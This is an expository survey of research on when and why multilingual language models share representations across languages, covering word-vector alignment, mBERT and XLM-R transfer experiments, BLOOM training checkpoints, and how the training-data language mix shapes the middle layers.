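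Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, make the strongest case against full convergence. They argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, that the mismatch comes from the data, and that larger models won't remove it. They also report that vision-language models with better-aligned components fail less often. Linear adapters like the one Venhoff and colleagues trained can still succeed, because an adapter can pass on enough information to answer many questions about an image without making the two representations match.

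## What did earlier multilingual encoders show about when languages share representations?

Well before the semantic hub hypothesis, researchers had found that a single model trained on many languages often represents them similarly, even when nothing in its training data marks which sentences are translations. Most of this work dates from 2013 to 2022 and concerns models much smaller than today's. These models were small enough to train repeatedly, so researchers could remove one factor at a time and see whether the languages still shared representations. The studies of Llama-2 and its successors mostly examine models that are already trained, so they can't show as directly what sharing depends on.

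### Matching separate word vectors

In 2013, a model typically gave each word a single vector, which stayed the same in every sentence. A small network learned these vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar contexts, such as "lake" and "river", ended up close together. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained English and Spanish vectors separately. They noticed that the vectors for "one" to "five" formed much the same pattern as those for "uno" to "cinco", apart from a rotation. They therefore looked for a matrix $W$ that maps each English vector $x_i$ close to the vector $z_i$ of its Spanish translation:

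$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W x_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

They fitted $W$ on the 5,000 most frequent words and tested it on the next 1,000. With several billion words of training text, the closest Spanish word was the right translation in 53% of cases, and the right one was among the five closest in 75%. Synonyms counted as errors. The researchers had removed all words with capital letters, so names couldn't inflate the result.

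This matrix can stretch the vectors as well as rotate them. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, restricted $W$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. If such a map places words on top of their translations, the two sets of vectors must already have had the same shape. With the English vectors of a small dictionary as the columns of $X$ and their translations as the columns of $Y$, the best map has an exact solution:

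$$W^* = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lVert WX - Y \rVert = UV^\top, \qquad U \Sigma V^\top = \text{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

Since $W$ doesn't change any lengths, minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing the total dot product between the mapped words and their translations. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits $YX^\top$ into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch $\Sigma$ gives the $W$ that maximizes this total.

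Conneau and colleagues then found a way to do without the dictionary. They trained one network to distinguish mapped English vectors from Spanish ones while adjusting $W$ to make it fail. Frequent words that were now each other's nearest neighbours served as the dictionary for the formula. The table shows how often the top candidate was a correct translation:

| From English to | With a dictionary | Without a dictionary |
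|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |

The shapes match well for closely related languages and much less well for distant ones. The match also depends on the text. For English and Italian, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 63.7% when Conneau and colleagues switched from general web pages to Wikipedia and used a slightly different kind of vector. They attribute most of the gain to the change of text, probably because words appear in more similar contexts in two Wikipedias than in two random collections of web pages.

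In the terms Doshi and colleagues later proposed, this is similarity without alignment, because the two sets of vectors have no common coordinates until someone computes $W$. But if the vectors of different languages already form similar shapes, a single model needs little more than a rotation to align them.

### Training on hidden words

BERT, which Google released in 2018, replaced fixed word vectors with hidden states that depend on the whole sentence. Its training hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. BERT is an *encoder*, a model that turns text into hidden states but isn't designed to write text. To apply it to a task, researchers usually add a small output layer and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples.

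Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, is the same kind of model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It has 12 layers, 179 million parameters and a single vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens for all the languages. Its training data included no translation pairs or language labels. Facebook researchers introduced XLM-R in 2019, using masked-word training on a much larger collection of web text in 100 languages.

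### Zero-shot transfer and its limits

The standard test of these models was zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on a task in one language, usually English, and tested it in another. If the hidden states for the two languages had nothing in common, training in the first should not improve performance in the second.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that mBERT could often perform a task well in one language after training on it in another. After learning to label names of people and places in English, mBERT reached an F1 score of 73.6 in Spanish, compared with 87.2 after training in Spanish. A difference in script did not by itself prevent this transfer. When trained to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, mBERT labelled 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, although it had never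 seen a labelled word in the Hindi script.

Transfer from English to Japanese was much weaker (49.4% accuracy) than from English to Bulgarian (87.1%). Pires and colleagues suggest that mBERT can apply a grammatical structure to a new vocabulary but can't adapt it to a different word order. When they fine-tuned on languages that put the verb before the object, average accuracy was 81.6% on others of this type and 66.5% on languages that put the verb last. But models fine-tuned on verb-last languages did about as well on other verb-last languages (64.2%) as on those with the English order (64.0%), so word order can't be the only cause.

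Transfer also depended on the script. In texts that mix Hindi and English, mBERT labelled 86.6% of words correctly when the Hindi was in its own script, but only 50.4% when it was in Latin letters. The model had learned to represent Hindi as it is written on Wikipedia, and this didn't transfer to the same words in Latin letters.

In *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, Wu and Dredze (2019) tested mBERT on five tasks and 39 languages. On XNLI, it scored 82.1% in English and 74.3% in Spanish, but 55.8% in Thai and 50.4% in Swahili, where guessing would give 33.3%. Grammatical analysis, which means linking each word to the one it depends on and naming the relation, was harder still. On Japanese, mBERT scored 15.7% after training on English and 87.4% after training on Japanese. So mBERT represented Japanese grammar well enough, but not in a form that an output layer trained on English could use.

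Wu and Dredze also trained linear classifiers to recognise 99 languages from the hidden states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every layer they tested. As in later results for Llama models, languages remained easy to tell apart even where the model transferred skills between them.

### Removing the shared vocabulary

Pires and colleagues proposed that languages come to share representations because they have some tokens in common, such as numbers and web addresses. A token like "2019" has the same input vector in every language. If the model has to represent it in one place, it may represent the words around it near that place too. Wu and Dredze found that the model did better on four of the five tasks in languages that shared more tokens with English. But these languages often resemble English in grammar as well, so the correlation doesn't show that shared tokens are the cause.

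K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, used an invented language to test the effect of shared tokens. They added a large constant to the code number of every character in English text. The result, "Fake-English", has the grammar and statistics of English but shares no characters with any other language. They trained small BERT models on two languages at a time. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered accuracy on XNLI from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi and from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian, so shared tokens contribute very little to the models' cross-lingual ability.

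The similarity between the languages must then lie in how they combine words. When K and colleagues swapped random tokens within each training sentence, accuracy fell to 43.1% in Hindi and 62.5% in Spanish at the strongest setting. When they replaced the target-language text with random words at their normal frequencies, accuracy was close to chance in all three languages. Some of the loss in these experiments may have little to do with sharing, because a model trained on scrambled text also learns each language less well, and K and colleagues report only the scores in the target language.

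### Removing shared parameters

Around the same time, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained eight-layer models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese. They gave the two languages separate vocabularies, and in further versions separate embeddings (the input vectors) or separate lower layers. The table shows the average change in points, compared with a model that shares everything:

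| What the researchers changed | XNLI | Names | Grammatical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia for English, web text for the other language | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| no shared tokens | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| separate embeddings | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| separate layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| separate embeddings and layers 1–3 | −7.8 | −10.0 | −4.3 |
| separate layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
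| separate embeddings and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

Transfer between languages worked without shared tokens and even without shared lower layers, but it mostly failed when only two layers were shared. In the most extreme version, French, the closest of the three languages to English, still scored 51.6% on XNLI, while Chinese fell to 34.4%, about chance.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues conclude that shared parameters are the main reason languages share representations. They suggest that a model saves capacity by representing similar meanings in the same place, which is easy if the languages' representations already have similar shapes. As evidence, they report that a linear map can align the hidden states of BERT models trained separately on different languages, as it can for older word vectors.

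Separate embeddings did more harm than separate tokens alone. With separate embeddings, each language also had its own output layer and its own position embeddings, the vectors that encode where a token stands in the text. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, isolated the effect of position embeddings in small models trained on English and an artificial copy of it. The two languages aligned less well when each had its own position embeddings. Shared position embeddings can thus link two languages that have no words in common.

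### Depth and capacity

K and colleagues also varied the size of their models, with Fake-English as the training language for XNLI and Russian as the test language. They kept the total number of parameters at about 136 million and changed the number of layers:

| Layers | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6% | 45.0% | 21.6 |
| 6 | 78.3% | 63.1% | 15.2 |
| 12 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 |
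| 24 | 78.9% | 67.6% | 11.3 |

Increasing the number of layers from 6 to 24 hardly changed the Fake-English score but raised the Russian score by 4.5 points. Depth therefore helps transfer beyond making the model better in general. This is consistent with a model needing several layers to turn language-specific tokens into a shared representation. The number of attention heads (the units that bring in information from other positions) made little difference, and one was enough.

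The effect of total capacity is less clear. With 12 layers, the gap shrank from 18.9 points at 4 million parameters to 15.0 at 12 million, then stayed between 13 and 15 up to 283 million. Dufter and Schütze found that too much capacity can weaken sharing, because a model with spare capacity can store two languages separately. Both findings could be right, because the effect may depend on the number of parameters relative to the amount of text. But we can't use either finding to predict how today's models behave, because they have far more parameters and far more text.

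### New embeddings for a frozen model

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, removed joint training altogether. They trained a model on English only, froze its layers, and then learned new embeddings for a second language by masked-word prediction. After fine-tuning the model on an English task, they replaced the English embeddings with the new ones. The resulting model was competitive with mBERT, although its layers had never been trained on the second language.

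Layers trained on one language can therefore process another. But the new embeddings had to work with the English layers, so, as with image adapters, this doesn't show that a model able to represent languages separately would share representations between them.

### Subtracting the average of each language

If mBERT's hidden states have content shared across languages but still make the languages easy to tell apart, they should contain a shared part and a language-specific part. Pires and colleagues found a simple way to separate the two. They ran 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through mBERT and averaged the hidden states in each sentence. They then added the average difference between German and English to each English sentence and looked for the nearest German one. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest sentence was the correct translation more than half the time.

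The average difference between the pairs is just the German average minus the English average, $m_{\text{DE}} - m_{\text{EN}}$. It would be the same if someone shuffled the pairs, so it contains no information about which sentences match. Adding it is also equivalent to subtracting each language's own average:

$$\lVert (v_{\text{EN}} + m_{\text{DE}} - m_{\text{EN}}) - v_{\text{DE}} \rVert = \lVert (v_{\text{EN}} - m_{\text{EN}}) - (v_{\text{DE}} - m_{\text{DE}}) \rVert$$

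The four-number example from the discussion of cosine similarity shows how much subtracting each language's average can change the result. Sentence A was (3, 0, 1, 0) in English and (0, 3, 1, 0) in Chinese, with a similarity of only 0.1. Sentence B was (3, 0, 0, 1) in English and (0, 3, 0, 1) in Chinese. The averages are (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for English and (0, 3, 0.5, 0.5) for Chinese. After subtraction, A becomes (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) in both languages, and the similarity rises to 1. The model in this example represents content identically in both languages, even though the original similarity was low.

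*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) proposed subtracting each language's average representation as a general method for making hidden states more independent of language. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) examined 88 languages in XLM-R and found that they occupied similar subspaces after this subtraction. The averages differed along directions that were fairly stable through the middle layers, while other directions encoded properties such as part of speech in the same way for many languages.

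The language-specific part of a hidden state also affects the output. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) reports that altering mBERT's hidden states can change the language of the words it predicts. Chang and colleagues changed the language of XLM-R's predictions by shifting hidden states from one language's average to another's. This is an early version of the account that Dumas and colleagues later tested in Llama-2, in which a hidden state is the sum of independent concept and language parts.

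Results from K and colleagues suggest that the separation isn't so clean in practice. XNLI tests whether a model can identify how two sentences are related, and they tried it with the two sentences in different languages. A model trained on Fake-English and Spanish scored 78.5% when both sentences were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish. With one in each, it scored 57.9% or 61.1%, depending on the order. If the model compared the two meanings in a common form, we would expect the mixed-language scores to fall between 70.9% and 78.5%. K and colleagues suggest that it may instead match words or phrases between the sentences. A leftover language component could also interfere, because it would differ between sentences in different languages. Zero-shot transfer wouldn't reveal the problem because it never mixes languages within an example.

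### Aligning first, predicting later

In mBERT, the nearest-neighbour test worked less well in the last few layers. Pires and colleagues suggest that the model needs more language-specific information there to predict the missing word. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) divides a fine-tuned mBERT into a lower part that aligns languages and an upper part that performs the task. Resetting the upper part before fine-tuning did little harm to transfer, but the lower part was essential. Consistent with this division, Wu and Dredze often got better transfer when they kept the lower layers fixed during fine-tuning, which presumably protected the alignment from English-only training.

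The order resembles the early and middle stages of today's generative models. The last stage differs because a generative model has to produce text in a particular language, whereas a fine-tuned encoder only has to output a label, which can be the same for every language.

### Which results apply to generative models?

Of the findings from earlier encoders, the geometry has held up best in generative models. Classifiers can still identify the input language from a model's representations, and Zhao, Guo and colleagues removed the directions that separate the languages' average representations without harming performance on mathematics. The weakness with distant languages also persists to some degree, at least for Japanese and Korean in Llama-3-8B.

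The experiments on causes are harder to repeat on large models, because each condition requires training a new model. Vocabulary overlap may matter just as little in a next-word predictor with billions of parameters, but none of the studies of already trained Llama models tests this. The closest recent experiment uses the toy model by Riemenschneider and Frank, in which two languages also came to use the same directions without sharing any tokens. The finding about position embeddings doesn't apply directly to Llama models, which encode position within attention and have no such vectors to share.

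The older experiments also provide little evidence about whether a dominant language anchors shared representations. K and colleagues trained on one gigabyte each of English, Spanish and Russian, so neither language in those pairs dominated, and skills still transferred between them. As with BLOOM, languages can share representations without a dominant language.

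## When during training do languages come to share representations?

To find out when sharing begins, researchers run the same test on successive checkpoints of one model, whereas the encoder experiments compared finished models that differed in one respect. In the small generative models studied most closely, much of the shift to shared representations seems to happen within the first 50 billion or so tokens, after the model has learned the basics of each language.

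### Why measurements give different dates

At each checkpoint, researchers can measure the similarity between the model's representations of translations, the overlap between the neurons that respond to a concept in different languages, zero-shot transfer between languages, or the effect of patching a concept from one language into another.

The same change can appear at different points in training depending on which of these measurements is used. Suppose that the similarity between a sentence and its translation rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, while the sentence's similarity to unrelated foreign sentences stays at 0.2 on average and at 0.5 for the closest one. Wu and colleagues' test compares the translation with the average, so the translation scores higher almost from the start. *MEXA* requires the translation to score higher than every unrelated sentence, so the pair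 counts as aligned only after the halfway point.

Transfer accuracy can give an even later date for when sharing begins, because the model must also represent the task well. Patching has a similar limitation. The experiment that swapped BOOK for LEMON only works if the model can translate words, so a failed patch at an early checkpoint could mean that the model doesn't share the concept or that it can't translate yet. A successful patch shows that sharing began by that checkpoint, but not exactly when.

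### Transfer in a copy of XLM-R

The first detailed study of this kind was *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022). Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer retrained the base version of XLM-R, an encoder, for 1.5 million steps and saved 39 checkpoints. They then froze each checkpoint and trained linear classifiers on its final hidden states, one language at a time.

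The model learned individual languages early and transfer between them later. For predicting which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, every language reached 98% of its best accuracy within 20,000 training steps. For XNLI, which tests how two sentences are related, most languages took more than 100,000. Language pairs reached 98% of their best transfer accuracy after an average of 115,000 steps for grammatical links and 274,000 for XNLI.

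Language pairs varied widely around the averages. Within a single language, the model almost always learned the tasks in the same order, but only about 21% of language pairs followed that order in transfer. Transfer also depended on direction. On XNLI, classifiers trained in 12 of the 14 other languages did at least as well in English as in their own language, while Swahili and Arabic were the hardest languages to transfer into. Cosine similarity and neuron overlap are the same in both directions, so neither can fully explain transfer.

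The results also depend on which layer is measured. Accuracy in the last layer often fell late in training, while accuracy in lower layers kept improving. On average, accuracy was 7.59 percentage points higher in the best layer than in the last one for naming grammatical relations, and 2.93 points higher for XNLI. Researchers who measured only the last layer could mistake a shift of information to lower layers for forgetting.

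### From separate to shared neurons in BLOOM

Most studies of this question in generative models use BLOOM because its developers released checkpoints from training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for neurons in BLOOM-560M that detect particular concepts. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", they collected English sentences with and without the concept and machine-translated them. They then scored how well each feed-forward neuron's activity distinguished the two groups in each language.

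At step 1,000, the scores for the same concept in different languages were weakly correlated. The correlation was much stronger by step 100,000 and hardly changed from then until step 400,000. By that point, two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 best neurons for a concept, whereas random sets would share less than 1%. Most of the sharing was in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The first layers also contained many concept neurons, but fewer of them were shared, probably because they responded to particular words. The same trends appeared in BLOOM-7B1, which has 7.1 billion parameters.

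At step 1,000, a classifier could identify the input language well from a single token's hidden state at any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer and dipped again in the middle layers before recovering towards the last layers.

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the neurons influence the output. They fixed the 500 best Spanish neurons for a concept at their typical values and let the model write from an empty prompt. At step 10,000, it mostly wrote Spanish. From step 100,000 on, it wrote more English than Spanish, and the examples were still about the concept. With the Spanish "earthquake" neurons at step 400,000, for instance, it wrote about strong earthquakes in Japan.

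This suggests that neurons selected from Spanish text had come to represent the concept without requiring Spanish output. It doesn't show that the concept was represented in English, because with an empty prompt the model may have defaulted to the most common language in its training data. Neurons selected from Swahili text didn't produce much Swahili at any checkpoint.

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, used measurements that separate meaning from language more directly. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through checkpoints of BLOOM-7B1 and compared the activity of all its feed-forward neurons. They calculated two differences between average similarities:

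$$\text{meaning} = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{same verse, different languages}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{different verses, different languages})$$

$$\text{language} = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{different verses, same language}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{different verses, different languages})$$

Together, the two scores would distinguish the two models in the earlier four-number example. Both models pass a translation test, but one mostly encodes language and the other mostly encodes meaning.

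During training, the meaning score rose, the language score fell, and fewer neurons contributed unusually strongly to one language. The model also got better at choosing the English ending of a story written in another language. But Bible verses are an easy test, because the same translations are widely available online and the model may have been trained on many of them.

### A collapse that may be a faulty file

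Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, found that the sharing of representations between languages dropped suddenly at points during training, although they had expected it to grow steadily. They studied BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, at six, eight and four checkpoints respectively. For each language, they found the 50 entries of the hidden state that best encoded a grammatical property such as number or gender, then counted how many of these entries two languages shared.

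In the largest model, the overlap grew throughout training. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it fell almost to zero at about step 400,000 and later recovered. In the smallest model, it collapsed at step 600,000, the last checkpoint. At both of these checkpoints, transfer to other languages was mostly at chance, and performance in English had dropped too.

Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may pass through poor configurations during training, but they mention a possible error in the saved files. For the smallest model, an error seems quite likely. Riemenschneider and Frank left out two of its checkpoints that appeared corrupted, and their series ends at step 400,000, before the collapse. Wang and colleagues found that the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 were identical and used neither. The steering experiment relies on step 10,000, but that file is probably labelled correctly,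 because its language-identification results resemble those from step 1,000.

The collapsed checkpoints also affect the evidence that overlap helps transfer. In the smallest model, average overlap correlated with XNLI transfer at 0.81, but this is based on six checkpoints, including the collapsed one. In the largest model, which had no collapse, the correlation was 0.40 over four checkpoints and not statistically significant. Correlations across individual language pairs were more consistent, ranging from 0.53 to 0.72 on the two tasks tested. But overlap and transfer can both increase with training even if neither causes the other.

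### Copying before translating

The released BLOOM checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when the change occurs. The smallest BLOOM saw about 341 billion tokens in just over 600,000 steps, so the gap between steps 10,000 and 100,000 runs from roughly 5 billion to 55 billion tokens. To get more closely spaced checkpoints, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with English making up half the text. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens, and tested word translation between all 72 ordered pairs of languages.

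The model learned to copy words before it learned to translate them. By 9.5 billion tokens of training, it could repeat a word correctly 94.1% of the time. But it also copied when it should have translated. At first it often repeated words from the examples in the prompt, and later it mostly repeated the word it had to translate. At the peak, copies made up 56.3% of its answers. Some early translations were correct only because the two words were identical or shared tokens. Shared tokens could also cause errors, as when the model translated the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French as "irréparable", which starts with the same token.

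The first correct translations between words with no tokens in common appeared after about 11 billion tokens of training, and copying then declined. This point falls within the gap in the BLOOM checkpoints, although the two models differ in size and training data. By the end of training, the model translated only 32.1% of words correctly.

Körner and colleagues take the change at 11 billion tokens as a sign that shared concept representations were developing. Translation accuracy alone can't establish this, because a model could learn direct links between particular words in two languages. Patching representations averaged over several languages into successive checkpoints, as Dumas and colleagues did with finished models, would help distinguish shared concepts from direct word links.

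### Changes after hundreds of billions of tokens

Bayazit and colleagues followed two larger models, OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, for much longer, using checkpoints from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. At each checkpoint, they applied the logit lens and the Gaussian mixture probe to sentences in 21 languages and recorded the probability each probe gave to its top language.

In OLMo-2, the mixture probe clearly favoured one language from the first checkpoint. The logit lens results settled after the first 20% to 30% of training. The logit lens also assigned some sentences with high confidence to a language other than their own, slightly more often as training went on. In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which both gave the top language a probability of about 0.9 in the late layers. The two probes agreed little throughout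 training in both models, and less in Apertus than in OLMo-2.

These results show that a model can reorganise how it represents languages after hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly in its late layers, where it prepares its output. They don't show when sharing began. A hidden state can strongly resemble one language and still have a meaning component in common with the hidden states of translations of the same text. The first checkpoint also comes well after the point in training at which BLOOM's concept neurons had become shared.

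### One board game in several languages

With natural text, it is hard to know which features of the languages lead a model to align them. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) therefore used Othello, a board game in which two players place pieces on 64 squares. Small models read the moves of a game and predicted a legal next move. Each "language" had its own tokens for the moves. An atomic language uses one token per move, a split language uses one to three, and a compositional language names the column and row separately, so a1 becomes "a" and "1".

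To play legally, a model has to keep track of the board. Hua and colleagues trained a probe to read the board from the hidden states for games in one language, then tested it on games in another. The table shows the share of squares it got right, depending on how many tokens the two languages had in common:

| Pair of languages | 0 shared | 1 shared | 2 shared | 4 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two atomic | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
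| atomic and split | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
| atomic and compositional | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

Without shared tokens, the probe did little better than it did on the input vectors, which contain almost no information about the board. When a model learned 20 atomic languages, some groups of languages aligned with each other but not with the rest. Two languages with no tokens in common also became more similar if each shared some with a third.

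The failure without shared tokens may have the same cause as in the modular-addition model. Turning an Othello board by 180 degrees or reflecting it along a diagonal leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. A model could therefore represent games in one language on a rotated board, and nothing in randomly generated games would favour the intended match. The probe would then misread the squares even though the model represented both languages equally well. Hua and colleagues found probes that read almost every piece in the wrong colour and counted these as aligned, but they made no such correction for rotated boards. Shared tokens would fix the orientation, which could explain why they matter so much here but hardly affected K and colleagues' encoders, since natural languages have few such symmetries.

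Alignment still didn't produce transfer. Hua and colleagues first trained models only on games with the same three opening moves, then fine-tuned them on a wider range of games in one language. Even with eight shared tokens and well-aligned hidden states, the models got worse in the other language.

Transfer appeared when the models received moves in either language but predicted the next move in a common third set of tokens. With this shared output, fine-tuning on one of two atomic languages helped the other just as much. This is probably because fine-tuning mainly changed how the model mapped a board to a move, and the languages didn't share that mapping when each had its own output tokens. Encoders fine-tuned on XNLI output the same labels for every language, so their transfer results may overstate how much alignment alone helps a model that must generate text in each language.

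### Does limited capacity force languages together?

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the shift in BLOOM to compression. On their account, a model first stores "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately, then merges them into one concept when it runs out of room.

The order of events fits this account, since concept neurons from Spanish text led to Spanish output early in training but not later. So does Zeng and colleagues' finding that strongly language-specific neurons declined in the larger BLOOM. But neither study measured when the model ran out of capacity. More overlap between neurons can't by itself show that limited capacity caused it, because overlap is what compression is supposed to explain.

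If lack of space is the cause, smaller models should share more than larger ones trained on the same data. The BLOOM models allow this comparison, but the results conflict. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training. Part of this difference is due to chance, because two random sets of 50 entries would share 4.9% in the smallest model, whose hidden states have 1,024 entries, and only 2.4% in the largest they tested, which has 2,048. Zeng and colleagues instead found that translations aligned better in larger models, across sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

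The Othello models also show that any pressure to save space isn't always enough to make languages share representations. They still formed separate groups when they had 20 or even 100 languages to learn, although a single representation of the board would have been the most compact.

Languages might also come to share representations because reuse is faster. If a neuron already detects earthquakes in English text, linking Spanish words to it may take less training than building a second detector, even in a model with spare capacity. This would fit the better alignment in larger models, but it doesn't explain why BLOOM seems to have had separate Spanish neurons first. Closely spaced checkpoints could help decide between the two explanations by showing whether separate detectors for the same concept merge or new languages attach to an existing one.

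## Does the mix of training data decide which language anchors the shared space?

Llama-2's training text was almost 90% English, so English words may appear in its middle layers simply because English was so common in that text. If so, the logit lens shows the model's default language, and the preference for "flower" over 花 isn't evidence of how the model represents the concept. Comparisons of models with different training data largely support this explanation of which language anchors the shared space. But it doesn't explain why languages share a space, because small models trained on a balanced mix of languages, or on no English, still use many of the same middle-layer features for several languages.

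### What the training data would predict

Suppose a middle-layer hidden state encodes the concept "flower" but not yet the language of the answer. If the model had to output a word at that point, its best prediction would weight each language by its frequency in the training text. Llama-2's data contains about 690 times as much English as Chinese. If both languages mention flowers at the same rate, "flower" should be about 690 times as probable as 花. Language frequencies alone could produce the fixed lean towards English described earlier.

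This is a simplification, since training rewards only the prediction after the last layer, and middle layers do contain information about the input language. But it leads to clear predictions:

| Training text | Expected reading in the middle layers |
|---|---|
| mostly English | English |
| mostly Chinese | Chinese, even for English input |
| half English, half Japanese | both, about equally |
| many languages, none dominant | no clear winner |
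| no English | never English |

The account doesn't predict whether translations will have similar hidden states. But if the shared space depended on English, a model trained without English shouldn't have one.

### Language probabilities with Bayes' rule

Comparing one Chinese word with its English translation doesn't show which language a whole reading belongs to. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated a probability for each language. They first counted how often each token $w$ occurs in each language $z$ in mC4, a multilingual collection of web text. Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the probability that a given token comes from a given language:

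$$p(z \mid w) = \frac{p(w \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(w \mid z')\,p(z')}$$

They then averaged over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its logit-lens probability:

$$p(z \mid h) = \sum_w p(z \mid w)\; p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

For example, suppose there are only two languages, "flower" is 99 times as frequent in English text as in Chinese text, the reverse is true of 花, and "2019" is equally frequent in both. If the lens gives these tokens probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, the probability of English is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 75%.

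Wu and colleagues gave every language the same prior $p(z)$. If the prior instead matched the language shares in Llama-2's training data, even 花 would count as 87% English in this example, and the method would find English almost everywhere. With equal priors, an English result has to come from the model's hidden states.

By this measure, English was the most probable language in the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3 when the models processed Chinese sentences. In Baichuan-2, Chinese was the most probable language for English sentences, while in BLOOM no language was clearly the most probable.

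These results match the predictions, but two of them are weaker evidence than they seem. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Baichuan-2's developers haven't disclosed its language shares, and groups it with models trained on roughly equal amounts of two languages. If its data is balanced, the training-data account predicts a mixture of the two languages, not Chinese readings for English sentences. The lack of a clearly dominant language in BLOOM may be a failure of the logit lens.

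### English, Japanese or both

Japanese models offer a better test because their developers published the language shares. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, an earlier version of the same study, compared three models with 13 billion parameters each. Swallow is a Llama-2 model that its developers trained further, mostly on Japanese, while LLM-jp learned from equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. The token counts below follow from the published shares:

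| Model | English tokens | Japanese tokens | Middle layers on Japanese cloze prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1,794 billion | 2 billion | English |
| Swallow | 1,804 billion | 92 billion | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 150 billion | 150 billion | Japanese, almost no English |

Models trained on more Japanese show more Japanese in their middle layers, as predicted, but not in proportion to their training data. If the proportions matched, LLM-jp would show both languages equally, but English is almost absent, presumably because the hidden state also encodes that the prompt is in Japanese. Swallow's training as a whole contained about 20 times as much English as Japanese, but its further training contained 9 times as much Japanese as English. Its middle layers show both languages, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the total amount of each language.

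The 2025 study added Chinese, French and Arabic, testing one further-trained model and one bilingual model for each. Most of the further-trained models still relied mainly on English in their middle layers. The French one, Claire-Mistral, gave French a low probability in translation even though its further training was entirely in French. The bilingual models mostly showed their own language. The Arabic one, Jais, is listed as doing so even though its training text contained twice as much English as Arabic, which would be unexpected if the training mix decided the language. This result is uncertain, though, because GPT-4 translated the Arabic test words and Zhong and colleagues couldn't check the translations by hand.

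The English stage can also change the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured "September" or "nine", the usual American answer, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. LLM-jp didn't make this mistake. If Llama-2 had merely preferred English tokens, its middle layers would have favoured "April" or "four". Since most of its training text was English, the data may have influenced which fact the model retrieved first as well as the language of the word.

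The school question is only one example. The larger follow-up used 49 questions about "our country" without naming it, and Llama-2's middle layers first favoured answers that fit the United States in every language tested. An American answer to these questions isn't strictly wrong, so the school question is a clearer example.

### When neither main language is the target

French and Chinese are both marginal in LLM-jp's training data. Yet Japanese was much more probable than English when the model had to answer in Chinese, and English was more probable than Japanese when it had to answer in French. The training data was the same in both cases, so language shares alone can't explain the difference. The model's default seems to shift towards whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language.

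Swallow was an exception. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable with French as the target than with Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suggest that French–Chinese word pairs in the training text might be responsible. Their later study offers a simpler explanation. When they varied the source and target languages separately, the earlier middle layers tended towards the main language closer to the source, and the later middle layers tended towards the main language closer to the target. The Chinese source could therefore have raised the probability of Japanese when the target was French.

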